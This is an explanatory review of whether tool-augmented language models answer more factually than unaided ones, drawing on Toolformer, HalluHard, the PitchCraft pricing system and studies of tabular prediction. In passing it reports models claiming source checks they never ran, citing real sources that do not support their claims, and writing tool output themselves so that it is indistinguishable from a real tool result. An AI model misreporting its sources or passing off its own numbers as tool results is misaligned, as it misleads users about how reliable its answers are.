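# Do tool-augmented language models give more factual answers than unaided ones?

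## What a tool adds to a language model, and what counts as a factual answer

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time. It chooses each piece by computing probabilities from the text so far and its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers set during training on a large body of text. An unaided model answers a question using only those parameters and the prompt. A tool-augmented model can also call outside programs while it answers and use what they return. These programs can be search engines, calculators, databases or statistical predictors, which are models trained separately on data to estimate a quantity or a probability.

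Researchers turned to tools because unaided language models fail in fairly predictable ways. According to *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), these models have no access to recent events, tend to make up facts, calculate imprecisely and don't know today's date. A search engine, calculator or calendar can supply what is missing. Whether the answers are then true more often depends on how the model uses what the tool returns.

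### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks by what percentage a museum's attendance grew if 389,750 people came one year and 412,300 the next. The developer has already described a calculator in the prompt, along with the format for calling it. The model writes a call in that format, with the expression (412,300 − 389,750) / 389,750. Software around the model recognises the format, pauses the model and sends the expression to the calculator, which returns 0.0579. The software adds this tool result to the context, the text from which the model computes its next words. The model then continues, writing that attendance grew by about 5.8%.

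Schick and colleagues built Toolformer this way and allowed it one call per question. Newer systems can repeat the loop many times before they answer. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and tool results for one answer.

The model writes both the call to the tool and the final answer, and it can get either wrong even when the tool works perfectly. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, sampled 50 wrong answers from tool-using models and sorted them by cause. With a search engine, about 60% of the errors began with a bad query, 10% with a bad search result and 30% with a wrong inference from a good result. With a calculator, about 80% began with the wrong input and the other 20% came after a correct calculation. In this small sample, the model caused most of the errors.

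In the same experiments, when a tool call failed, for instance because the model had written a malformed calculation, the software had the model write the tool's output itself. Traces are worth keeping because a reader who saw only the final answer could not have told a number the model wrote this way from one the calculator returned.

### Documents, computations and estimates

Tools differ in what determines whether their output is correct. A search engine returns all or part of a document, which may be outdated, wrong or about something else. A database lookup also depends on its source, since a stored record is only as accurate as the information someone entered.

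A calculator or a piece of code computes an exact result for its input, but the input may be wrong for the question. Schick and colleagues give an example in which a medical text reports that 85 patients, or 23%, reached hospital alive, then gives the share of them who had a heart condition. The model called the calculator to divide 85 by 23. The calculator correctly returned 3.70, but that number is irrelevant to the passage.

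A statistical predictor returns an estimate, such as a house's price based on its size and location, or the probability that an image shows a tumour. It can run correctly and still miss the true value, because it infers an unseen case from other cases. Its output enters the model's context as plain digits, just as a calculator's does, so the model has no basis for reporting a margin of error unless the tool's description or the result includes one.

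A tool's name does not always show what kind of tool it is. Toolformer's "question answering" tool returned short replies such as "New Haven, Connecticut", which look like entries in a reference book, but another language model, Atlas, generated them with the help of retrieved text.

### Factual and grounded

An answer is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the model based it on. It is grounded if evidence the model had, such as a tool result or a cited source, supports it. An answer can have either property without the other. The examples in the table use an invented question about the year a town's bridge opened, and we assume the true year is 1932.

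| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The model searches, finds 1932 in the council's records and answers 1932. | The model searches, finds 1923 on a travel blog and answers 1923. |
| **Not grounded** | The model runs no search and answers 1932 from its training. | The model runs no search and answers 1928. |

Another fault is fabrication, which means giving a false account of where a claim came from. If the model runs no search but writes "according to the council's records, the bridge opened in 1932", it has fabricated a check of the records, even if the year is correct.

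Each property needs its own test. An answer key is enough to mark the year right or wrong, but it gives an evaluator no information about the search. Confirming that the answer matches the blog requires the trace, which won't show whether the blog was wrong. A tool can also improve one property more than the other. For example, web search may reduce the number of false answers but still leave claims that the cited pages do not support.

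### When a prediction is true

It is harder to judge whether an estimate is factual, because the outcome it predicts often hasn't happened yet. Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant what a new kitchen will cost, and a predictor trained on past jobs returns 16,000. The final bill is 18,400. From the same tool result, the assistant could have written "the model estimates 16,000", which remains true after the bill arrives because it describes only the predictor's output, or "it will cost 16,000", which is false because it describes the bill.

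A model can easily present a tool's output as fact. *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022), one of the earliest papers on tool use, illustrates its method with a weather lookup that returns a forecast high of 20°C. In the illustration, the model answers that today's high "will be 20C". The example is only meant to show the format, and most readers know that a weather forecast can be wrong. They may be less likely to doubt a price or a diagnosis.

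Statisticians have a better form for such claims, the prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. For example, "There is a 90% chance that the bill will fall between 13,000 and 19,000" gives both an estimate and its uncertainty. One bill cannot prove or refute this claim, because even if it is right, about one bill in ten should fall outside the range, as a bill of 21,000 would. Testing the predictor means checking over many jobs whether roughly nine bills in ten fall inside the stated ranges.

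Careful wording alone is therefore not enough, because "The model estimates 16,000" would be just as true if the predictor were worthless. To judge whether the homeowner is better informed, an evaluator has to check both that the answer presents the estimate as an estimate and that the predictor is accurate on jobs like this one.

### The comparison that the question needs

To find out whether tools make answers more factual, an evaluator has to ask the same model the same questions with and without them. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how training affects tool use, ran each trained model on 6,431 questions with tools available, then again with the tool descriptions removed, using the same decoding settings and scoring. Questions that the model answered without calling a tool still counted in both runs.

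Within a single run, answers that used a tool can't be fairly compared with those that did not, because the model may call tools on the harder questions. Toolformer did this on T-REx, a set of factual statements with a missing word. Under ordinary decoding, it called a tool for 40.3% of the questions and got 44.3% of the rest right without help. With tools disabled, it got only 34.9% of all the questions right, so the questions for which it had not called a tool were easier.

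Even in a well-controlled comparison, a single average can hide the errors that tools introduce. In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, tools correct 40 answers that the model got wrong without them, but lead it to get 15 others wrong that it had answered correctly. The average would reflect only the net gain of 25 correct answers.

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
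| **Right without tools** | 110 | 15 broken | 125 |
| **Wrong without tools** | 40 fixed | 35 | 75 |
| **Total** | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 62.5% to 75%, a net gain of 12.5 points. A tool that fixed 25 answers and broke none would give the same gain, but with this tool the model gives false answers to 15 of the 125 questions (12%) that it got right unaided. Significance tests for paired comparisons also use the counts of fixed and broken answers.

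In practice, tools often turn right answers into wrong ones. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model that reads images as well as text, 11,572 questions about pictures, with and without web search and code. Tools raised its accuracy from 57.81% to 60.13%, but they also turned 9.70% of all answers, over 1,100, from right to wrong. On WorldVQA, one of the six question sets, tools turned 7.27% of the answers from right to wrong and must have corrected a similar number, because average accuracy hardly changed (36.27% against 36.32%). Average accuracy alone can therefore hide the effects of tools.

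It is less clear why a tool would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Pan and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning per turn shrank by 60% to 90% when it had tools, and they suspect that retrieved text displaces what the model could have worked out from the image. They add that shorter reasoning does not by itself explain the errors. Some reversals are surely noise, since a model that samples its words can answer the same question differently on two tries. *$R^2$* (2026), which studies redundant use of visual tools, guards against this by running each question five times with tools available and five times without them. It counts a question as harmed by tools only if the model answers correctly in at least four of the runs without tools and at most two of the runs with tools available, and calls a tool in at least three of the latter.

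### Why tools should help at all

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) make a mathematical argument about the recall of facts in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They define a fact as a triple of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". They then ask how large a model must be to hold any possible collection of such facts in its weights.

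The proof is a counting argument. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. If attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values, then one person's attributes can combine in as many ways as the product of those numbers, and for $|N|$ people one raises that product to the power $|N|$. Each possible collection of facts needs a setting of its own. Taking logarithms gives

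$$P \geq \frac{|N|}{b}\sum_{a}\log_2|V_a|,$$

so for a fixed set of attributes the parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

In their test data, each invented person had a birthplace (7 options), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which comes to about 31 bits. They cite earlier measurements that put the practical capacity of language models near 2 bits per parameter, so each person should need about 16 parameters, or 4 per fact. But the small models they trained from scratch needed about 8 parameters for each additional fact to reach 95% recall. Facts that follow a pattern need fewer parameters. When members of a family shared a birthplace and an address, smaller models were enough.

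A model that queries a database does not have to grow in this way. It has to recognise which attribute the question is about, copy the name into a query, and copy the returned value into the answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer (the standard design of language models) with at most eight layers can do this, and that the size it needs depends on the number of attributes, so adding people enlarges the database but not the model.

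The proof shows that such a model exists but does not guarantee that training will find it. In the experiments, models with access to a database still memorised the answers when the training set held fewer than about 1,000 facts, and they failed on new databases. With more facts, they learned to query the database, even for facts that were not in the training set. As existing models of up to 8 billion parameters memorised more new facts, their scores on a general language test fell, most of all for the smaller models. Training them to use the database instead left those scores almost unchanged.

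The theorem assumes that the database is correct. A model that copies a wrong record gives an answer that is grounded but false. The theorem also covers only the lookup of stored facts, so it gives no reason to expect that a statistical predictor will make answers truer. The benefit of using a predictor depends on how good it is.

### Early gains and a stronger baseline

The first experiments looked very favourable to tool use. In 2022, Parisi and colleagues trained language models of three sizes to call a search index or a formula solver. On Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, their smallest model with search (220 million parameters) beat an unaided model with 3 billion. However, the test favoured the model with search, because the team had built the index from the Wikipedia passages that contained the answers.

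Toolformer followed in 2023. Schick and colleagues had a 6.7-billion-parameter model insert trial calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. They then tested the trained model with its calls enabled and disabled, which is the comparison described above. Enabling calls raised its score from 14.8 to 40.4 on the arithmetic problems of ASDiv and from 34.9 to 53.5 on T-REx. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the score rose only from 46.7 to 48.8, while the much larger GPT-3 reached 65.9 with no tools.

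Jacovi and colleagues then asked whether a prompt could get similar gains from a model without special training. They used a few-shot setting, in which the model sees only a handful of worked examples of tool use, and ran 342 experiments with four models, four sets of questions and five ways of using the tools. They suspected that earlier work had put the unaided model at a disadvantage, often by making it imitate the tool-using format with the tool switched off, so they added a baseline that reasoned step by step. An unaided baseline did best in 10 of the 16 pairings of model and question set. Tools did not help more on rare names or large numbers, where one would most expect them to, and they made the prompts five to ten times as long.

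These results count against few-shot prompting with the models of that time. They do not contradict the Toolformer results, because that model was trained on tool calls. Jacovi (2024) wrote in *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* that training looked more promising, and named Gemini, GPT-4 and Command-R as examples. Developers now commonly train models to use tools, some of them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The 342 experiments did not cover such models.

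The benefit of tools varies a lot among recent models. On *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding details in crowded images, tools corrected 129 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers and made 15 of its right answers wrong. For Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, they corrected 26 answers and made 17 wrong. The benefit also depends on the type of question. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), most models did worse with tools than reasoning without them on tables and mathematics, where the tools returned values that the model still had to combine.

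## Web search: fewer false answers, but claims their sources do not support

Web search works best on short questions that a single page can settle. SimpleQA, a widely used test, consists of questions with one brief, undisputed answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-4o Search Preview reaches 90% accuracy on SimpleQA, and GPT-5-thinking with web search reaches 95.1%. An estimated 3% of the test's questions contain errors, so a perfect model would score about 97%.

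Measuring how much search helps a model requires comparing its scores with and without search on the same questions. The FACTS Leaderboard, which Google released in December 2025, uses different questions for its Parametric part, where models answer from memory, and its Search part, where they can query the web through the Brave search engine. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a review for newsrooms, presents the results as evidence that search tools help, but a gap between the two scores could simply mean that one set of questions is easier.

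Hacks/Hackers also point out that Google built the benchmark and that Google's own model leads it. In Google's favour, they note that Google keeps some questions private, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test, and accepts models from other developers.

Some short questions are hard to look up. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models such as GPT-4.1 almost never correctly answer the questions in its main set, Seal-0. The team chose the questions for their difficulty, so these scores don't measure how often an ordinary search fails, but they are a reason not to treat 95% on SimpleQA as the accuracy of search in general.

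When answers are long, how much search helps depends heavily on the subject. LongFact questions call for long answers on topics that the web covers well. The GPT-5 models can answer them without browsing and hallucinate only around 1% of their claims, so search has almost nothing left to correct. Its effect is easier to see when the answers are long and the details obscure, which is what Fan and colleagues designed their benchmark, HalluHard, to test.

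### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the law questions come from an earlier evaluation of legal research tools. One is whether a court would admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The language model GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the medical questions from clinical guidelines such as those from NICE, the British health body. Half of the scientific papers are niche, with 5 to 30 citations, and half are well known, with more than 1,000.

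The team used older papers and guidelines so that the models would probably have seen them in training. This removes one of the usual advantages of search, access to recent events. If search helps here, it is mainly by supplying details that the models had a chance to learn but cannot reliably recall.

Each conversation has three turns. After the model replies, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question that a user might ask. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations. In the sample conversation on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then how to test for it in a simple way, and then how to test longer answers.

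The second reply in that conversation recommends SimpleQA, describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", and cites the paper that introduced the test. This description has reference grounding, because the paper exists and the reply identifies it correctly. But the paper requires that "reference answers should not change over time", which is nearly the opposite. The description therefore lacks content grounding, meaning that the cited source does not support it.

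Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if it fails on either point. They take up to five claims from each reply and give them to an LLM judge, a language model that looks up and reads the cited sources. Its verdicts on content matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time. To limit the cost, the researchers judged conversations from 100 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine. Each conversation has three replies, so there are at most 1,500 claims per model in each field.

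The coding questions need a different method because models rarely cite sources for code. The judge reads the whole reply and marks it as hallucinated if it installs or imports something that does not exist, calls a function that does not exist, or gives a real function an invented argument. For example, `pandas.read_jsonl` sounds plausible, but pandas, a Python library for handling data, has no such function. The judge checked all 200 coding conversations, which contain 600 replies per model.

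### What search changed

Fan and colleagues ran two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, both with and without search. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The table gives the percentage of claims that were hallucinated or, for coding, the percentage of replies that were.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
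| **Opus 4.5, unaided** | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| **Opus 4.5, with search** | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking, unaided** | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search** | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search lowered the average by about 30 points for Opus 4.5 and 16 points for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Two model upgrades, measured without search, lowered it less. Moving from Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its family, to Opus 4.5 cut it by about 20 points, from 79.5% to 60.0%, and moving from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking cut it by 11 points.

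Search also changed which model did better. GPT-5.2 Thinking had the lower average by about 6 points without search, but Opus 4.5 had the lower average by 8 points with it. A model's unaided score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will use search results.

The gains varied widely by field. Over 90% of the improvement in Opus 4.5's average came from research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse in law (35.6% with search, 33.5% without), and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in coding (29.0% with search, 25.7% without).

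These two increases are probably noise. Chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in five if every claim or reply were independent, and more often in practice, because claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. Changing how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering made a bigger difference to its unaided law score, which was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The figures show neither harm nor benefit from search in these two cases.

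Search may help less in law because many legal questions require applying a settled rule to a set of facts, and a model that has found the right rule can still apply it badly. In the mechanic's case, the hard part is deciding whether the rule against hearsay (testimony about what someone said outside court) excludes his remark. This would not explain the result for Opus 4.5, whose rate in law fell from 44.8% to 33.0% with search.

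### Real sources and unsupported claims

The unaided models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had to cite their sources from memory. If a model correctly recalls a recommended dose but cites a guideline that does not exist, HalluHard counts the claim as hallucinated. An average of 60.0% therefore does not mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false, and some of the gain from search comes from finding real documents to cite.

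On the research questions, Fan and colleagues report that when Opus 4.5 used search, the share of its claims with a reference error fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with a content error fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content errors from 73.8% to 51.6%.

These figures overlap because a source that does not exist cannot support a claim, so most claims with a reference error also have a content error. Subtracting the share of claims with reference errors from the total share of hallucinated claims leaves the share of claims whose source is real and correctly identified but does not support them.

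| Out of 100 claims on research questions | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Reference right, claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.5, unaided** | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| **Opus 4.5, with search** | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking, unaided** | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search** | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

Search reduced both kinds of failure for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, it removed most of the bad references but barely changed the number of unsupported claims that cited a real source (47.2 against 46.2).

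With search, both models represented their sources more accurately. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a correct reference for many more of its claims, so more of them could fail on content alone. But among claims with a correct reference, the share that the source did not support fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

Web search can reduce the number of errors in an answer, but those that remain are harder for a reader to catch. Someone who looks up an invented paper will soon find that it does not exist. If the paper is real and on the right topic, the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, and many will stop checking once they see that the link works.

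### Why a model misreports a source it has found

Part of the explanation is that the models could not open PDFs from the links their searches returned, although the judge could. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model might find the right paper, get only its title and a short extract, and fill in the rest from memory or by guessing. If so, a search tool that opens PDFs should remove some of these errors without any change to the model.

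The choice of sources probably mattered too. Claude cited many more encyclopaedic pages than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in content errors. An encyclopaedia article is usually an ordinary web page that the model can read in full, so it is easier to report accurately. A specialist would often prefer the original paper, but HalluHard gives no credit for citing it, so some of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from citing easier material.

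Fan and colleagues also suggest why content errors are more common than reference errors even without search. A paper's title appears in many bibliographies, indexes and discussions online, but the details of its method may appear only in the paper itself, so a model's training data contains the title many times and the details perhaps once. They think the same applies to code, where function names are common online and exact descriptions of what the functions do are much rarer. In the coding replies, invented function calls outnumbered invented packages and imports.

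A smaller experiment in the same study tested how models respond when they have little information about a subject. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about artworks and papers. Some were real but obscure, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and were more likely to guess when it was real but obscure.

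HalluHard's website calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which a question seems answerable and the model fills in the missing details with likely ones. HalluHard hypothesizes that an invented title matches nothing consistent in the training data, while an obscure real one has left some trace. A guess about the real item also has some chance of being right, so the model has an incentive to guess.

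Search should help most with such half-remembered facts, provided the model uses it. In many systems the model decides when to search, and if a partial memory is enough to make it answer, it could also be enough to make it skip the search. The experiment did not test this possibility, since it measured how often models hallucinated or declined to answer.

### Coding as a check on the result

On HalluHard's coding questions, the judge checks only for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist, so an unaided model that remembers a library correctly gets full credit without having to cite a source from memory. Of the HalluHard results, the coding results come closest to testing whether search makes the content of an answer more factual.

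Here, the number of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies that contained an invention fell by half with search, from about 193 of 600 to about 95. For Opus 4.5, the number rose from about 154 to 174, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus 4.5 had less room to improve because it started with a lower rate, but GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate with search was well below Opus 4.5's rate with or without it. In research and medicine, Opus 4.5 gained far more from search than GPT-5.2 Thinking did.

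The coding test checks only whether a program's functions are real, so a program can pass even if it gives the wrong result. One invented function fails the whole reply, so longer programs have more chances to fail.

### Limits of the comparison

Only two models had results both with and without search. Fan and colleagues also tested Gemini 3, but they left out its search setting because their judge could not open the links that its search tool returned. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had no built-in search in the interfaces they used. The improvement may be typical of search-enabled models, but its size is hard to predict because it differed between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

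A model's runs with and without search also share only their opening questions. A language model writes each follow-up in response to the conversation so far, and search changes the model's replies, so the questions differ from the second turn on. This makes the conversations more realistic, but it means one cannot pair claims across the two runs and count how many search corrected or made false.

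Errors also carry over between turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in later ones, and in the fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose over the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this rise to the model building on earlier mistakes that remain in its context. In coding the rate fell, because users tend to move from asking for a whole program to asking for a fix to one function. The published averages cover all three turns, so someone who asks a single question about a paper or a guideline would probably see a lower rate.

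Another limit is that a model can avoid errors by making fewer claims, and the number of claims does vary. When GPT-5.2 answered law questions without reasoning first, the judge's software extracted 1,267 claims with 647 different references, compared with 1,477 claims and 920 references at the highest reasoning effort. Checking at most five claims per reply keeps long answers from counting for more than short ones, but it does not make the claims equally informative. Five correct but general claims would score better than five precise claims with one error, even if the precise answer was more useful.

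HalluHard tests only whether claims are grounded in their sources, so a claim that accurately reports an outdated medical page does not count as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat errors in retrieval and reasoning as separate problems from hallucination.

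## A trained pricing model called by a language model: the PitchCraft system

PitchCraft, a system that writes sales proposals, uses a statistical predictor to suggest a price. A language model chooses the predictor's inputs and how to use its output. Readers who doubt the suggested price have no cited page to check, as they would for a claim from a web search.

In *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)*, Chen and Bibi (2026) present PitchCraft as an example of the approach they name in the title, which is to give a language model a trained predictor to call. Both work at Legacy AI LLC, the agency that built PitchCraft and uses it for its own proposals, and they submitted the paper to a hackathon for Google's Gemini models. All the evidence about the system therefore comes from people with a stake in it.

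### From a sales call to a price

PitchCraft runs two Gemini agents in sequence. The first receives the transcript of a call with a possible client and looks up the client's revenue and background on the web. Separate calls to a language model then score, from 1 to 5, how urgent the client's problem is (which Chen and Bibi call "pain severity") and how difficult the technical integration will be.

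The second agent turns this material into six features: the client's revenue, the project's expected length in weeks, the two scores, the project phase and the type of technology (no-code, low-code or custom). It sends them to the predictor, receives a price, considers whether to change it, and writes the proposal, including a passage that justifies the price.

Chen and Bibi express the first two steps as

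$$\mathbf{x} = \phi(\mathbf{z}), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is all the information the agent has about the client, $\phi$ is the function that extracts features from it, $\mathbf{x}$ is the resulting list of numbers, $f$ is the trained predictor and $\hat{y}$ is the price it predicts.

The predictor always returns the same price for the same features, but, as Chen and Bibi acknowledge, the language model that performs $\phi$ can score the same call differently on two runs. They make the agents write their output in a fixed format so that each field holds the right type of data. This prevents an agent from writing "fairly hard" where the predictor needs a number, but not from writing 4 where the right score is 3.

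The predictor uses XGBoost, a widely used program for boosting decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a project will take more than ten weeks. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. PitchCraft's predictor has 50 trees, each limited to three questions in a row, because larger trees could memorise such a small dataset.

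### What the test measured

The dataset has 70 records. Chen and Bibi say that 40 come from the agency's real deals and that a language model generated the other 30 from statistics about the real ones. They reviewed every generated record and edited or regenerated any with an implausible price, such as a long, complex project for under $5,000. But the paper numbers the real deals 2 to 21 and the synthetic ones 22 to 71, which would mean 20 real and 50 synthetic records if each record had its own number.

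Chen and Bibi trained the predictor on 56 records and tested it on the remaining 14. Some clients had bought several phases of a project, so all of a client's records went into the same set. Otherwise the predictor could have scored well by matching test records to clients in its training data.

On the test set, the predictor reached an $R^2$ of 0.807, so its squared errors totaled about 19% of those from guessing the average test price every time. Its mean absolute error was $3,688, or about 23% of the dataset's average price of $16,309. Prices ranged from $2,738 to $40,000, so an error of that size would matter much more on a small project than on a large one.

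Fourteen records are too few to estimate these figures precisely. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, did nearly as well as XGBoost on the same records, with an $R^2$ of 0.782. XGBoost had a clearer lead (0.816 against 0.565) in cross-validation, where Chen and Bibi repeatedly trained on part of the 56 training records and tested on the rest. But even then, its mean absolute error was only about $450 lower.

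The test set may also contain synthetic records, about six of the 14 if the split was proportionate. A language model generated the "true" prices in the synthetic records, and Chen and Bibi approved them. Accuracy on those records therefore measures agreement with the authors' sense of what a project should cost. Chen and Bibi give no separate score for real deals.

Even the real deals in the dataset show only what the agency charged, not whether the client accepted the quote, so the predictor can at best estimate the agency's usual price for a project. Past deals can support or contradict a factual claim such as "We would normally charge about $16,000 for this", but not an offer such as "Our price is $16,000", which the agency makes true by quoting it.

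The predictor returns a single number, although Chen and Bibi recommend that such tools also return prediction intervals and plan to add them. In testing, the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was $4,720. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a rough 90% interval would extend about $7,800 either side of the estimate. For an estimate of $16,300, that interval would run from $8,500 to $24,100.

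Chen and Bibi did not ask Gemini to price the same projects without the predictor, so their results can't show whether the tool makes its prices more accurate. They compared XGBoost only with ridge regression and with a version of XGBoost without the integration score. They report that PitchCraft cut the time to create a proposal from over three hours to under ten minutes, but that is a comparison with doing the work by hand. They also claim that PitchCraft eliminated variance in pricing, which is hard to accept because a language model scores the inputs and can change the result.

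### Three sources of error

The test also did not cover the price that PitchCraft finally writes. Let $p$ be that price, $y$ the price the agency would have charged, $\mathbf{x}$ the features that the language model extracted, and $\mathbf{x}^*$ the correct features. The total error is then

$$p - y = \underbrace{f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}^*)}_{\text{misread features}} + \underbrace{f(\mathbf{x}^*) - y}_{\text{predictor error}} + \underbrace{p - f(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{adjustment}}.$$

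The published score measures only the predictor's error, because the test treated the dataset's features as correct and did not evaluate anything after the predictor's output.

Misread features could matter just as much. The integration score influences the price more than any other feature, and removing it lowered the cross-validated $R^2$ from 0.816 to 0.599. Chen and Bibi also varied this score for an otherwise typical project, an eight-week custom job for a client with $1 million in revenue. The predicted prices for scores of 1 to 5 were about $4,900, $6,500, $8,100, $11,200 and $14,800. Scoring the project 4 instead of 3 therefore adds about $3,100, close to the predictor's average error on the test set.

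In an invented example that uses those figures, the agency would have charged $9,000 for a project whose correct integration score is 3. On the call, the client complains at length about an old database, and the language model scores the project 4. It then adds 10% to the predictor's price because the integration sounds difficult.

| Step | Price | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with the correct score of 3 | $8,100 | −$900 (predictor error) |
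| Predictor with the misread score of 4 | $11,200 | +$3,100 (misread feature) |
| Price in the proposal | $12,320 | +$1,120 (adjustment) |
| **Total error** | | **+$3,320** |

A test of the predictor alone would show an error of only $900. The other two errors both occurred because the language model overestimated the difficulty and then raised the price for it twice.

Errors can also cancel out. If the language model had instead cut the price by $2,200, the proposal would have been exactly right despite the wrong score. To separate the errors, an evaluator needs the trace and the price the agency would have charged. After an expert rescores the call, the evaluator can rerun the predictor with the corrected score and compare the new result with the one in the trace and with the final price.

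Chen and Bibi argue that a 23% error is commercially acceptable because the agent doesn't simply copy the estimate. In their example, the predictor returns $16,200 and the agent recommends $18,000, citing the client's $5 million revenue and high pain severity. But the predictor had already used both as inputs. Its estimate is a single number that doesn't show how much they contributed, so the agent may be charging for them twice. A client's need for something outside the six features, such as weekend support, would be a better reason to change the price.

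### How well language models predict without a tool

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested how well a language model predicts from examples alone, which PitchCraft's developers did not do. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of labelled examples and asked it to classify new rows without tools or code. They compared it with eight standard statistical methods, including logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar known cases).

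Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked whether Claude had already memorised the datasets. They removed every example of one class from each dataset's training data, then asked Claude and eight statistical methods to predict the class of the removed rows. The statistical methods all scored zero, because a method that learns only from the examples can't name a class it has never seen. Claude recovered the original labels of two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer, almost perfectly. Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded four datasets that Claude appeared to have memorised and four that contained nothing to learn, which left 11 of the original 19.

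On those 11, Claude's average accuracy was 64%. Its improvement over always guessing the most common class was about 42% as large as the best statistical method's.

The number of columns seems to be the main obstacle. Garnelo and Czarnecki rewrote the data with different numbers of columns, making each column a random mixture of the original ones. As columns were added, the statistical methods held steady or improved, but Claude got worse. With about 16 columns or more, on most datasets it did no better than guessing the most common class. Claude could still read wide tables. When one column contained the answer, it usually found and copied it, even among 60 others. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference.

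Claude's explanations were also unreliable. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked it to state the rule behind its predictions on 20 simple tasks with two features. The stated rule did not match the data in 14 of the tasks, including four where the predictions were largely right.

In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tested how well a language model predicts quantities, a task closer to pricing. They generated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little random noise, so linear regression was the ideal method. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, on 1,000 new cases. The table gives the model's mean absolute error for two versions of the data, which differ in how the input variables are distributed.

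| Method | Normal inputs | Exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the training average | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples in the prompt | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, further trained on 4,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Random forest, 4,000 examples | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Linear regression, 4,000 examples | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini beat the simple average but had about ten times the error of linear regression. The regression had far more data, but this explains only part of the gap, because GPT-4o-mini gained little or nothing when the number of examples rose from 10 to 500. TabPFN, a model designed for tables, reached an error of 0.10 with 500 examples of the exponential kind. With 10, its average error was 1.05, worse than GPT-4o-mini's. A general language model may therefore be competitive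 when there is very little data.

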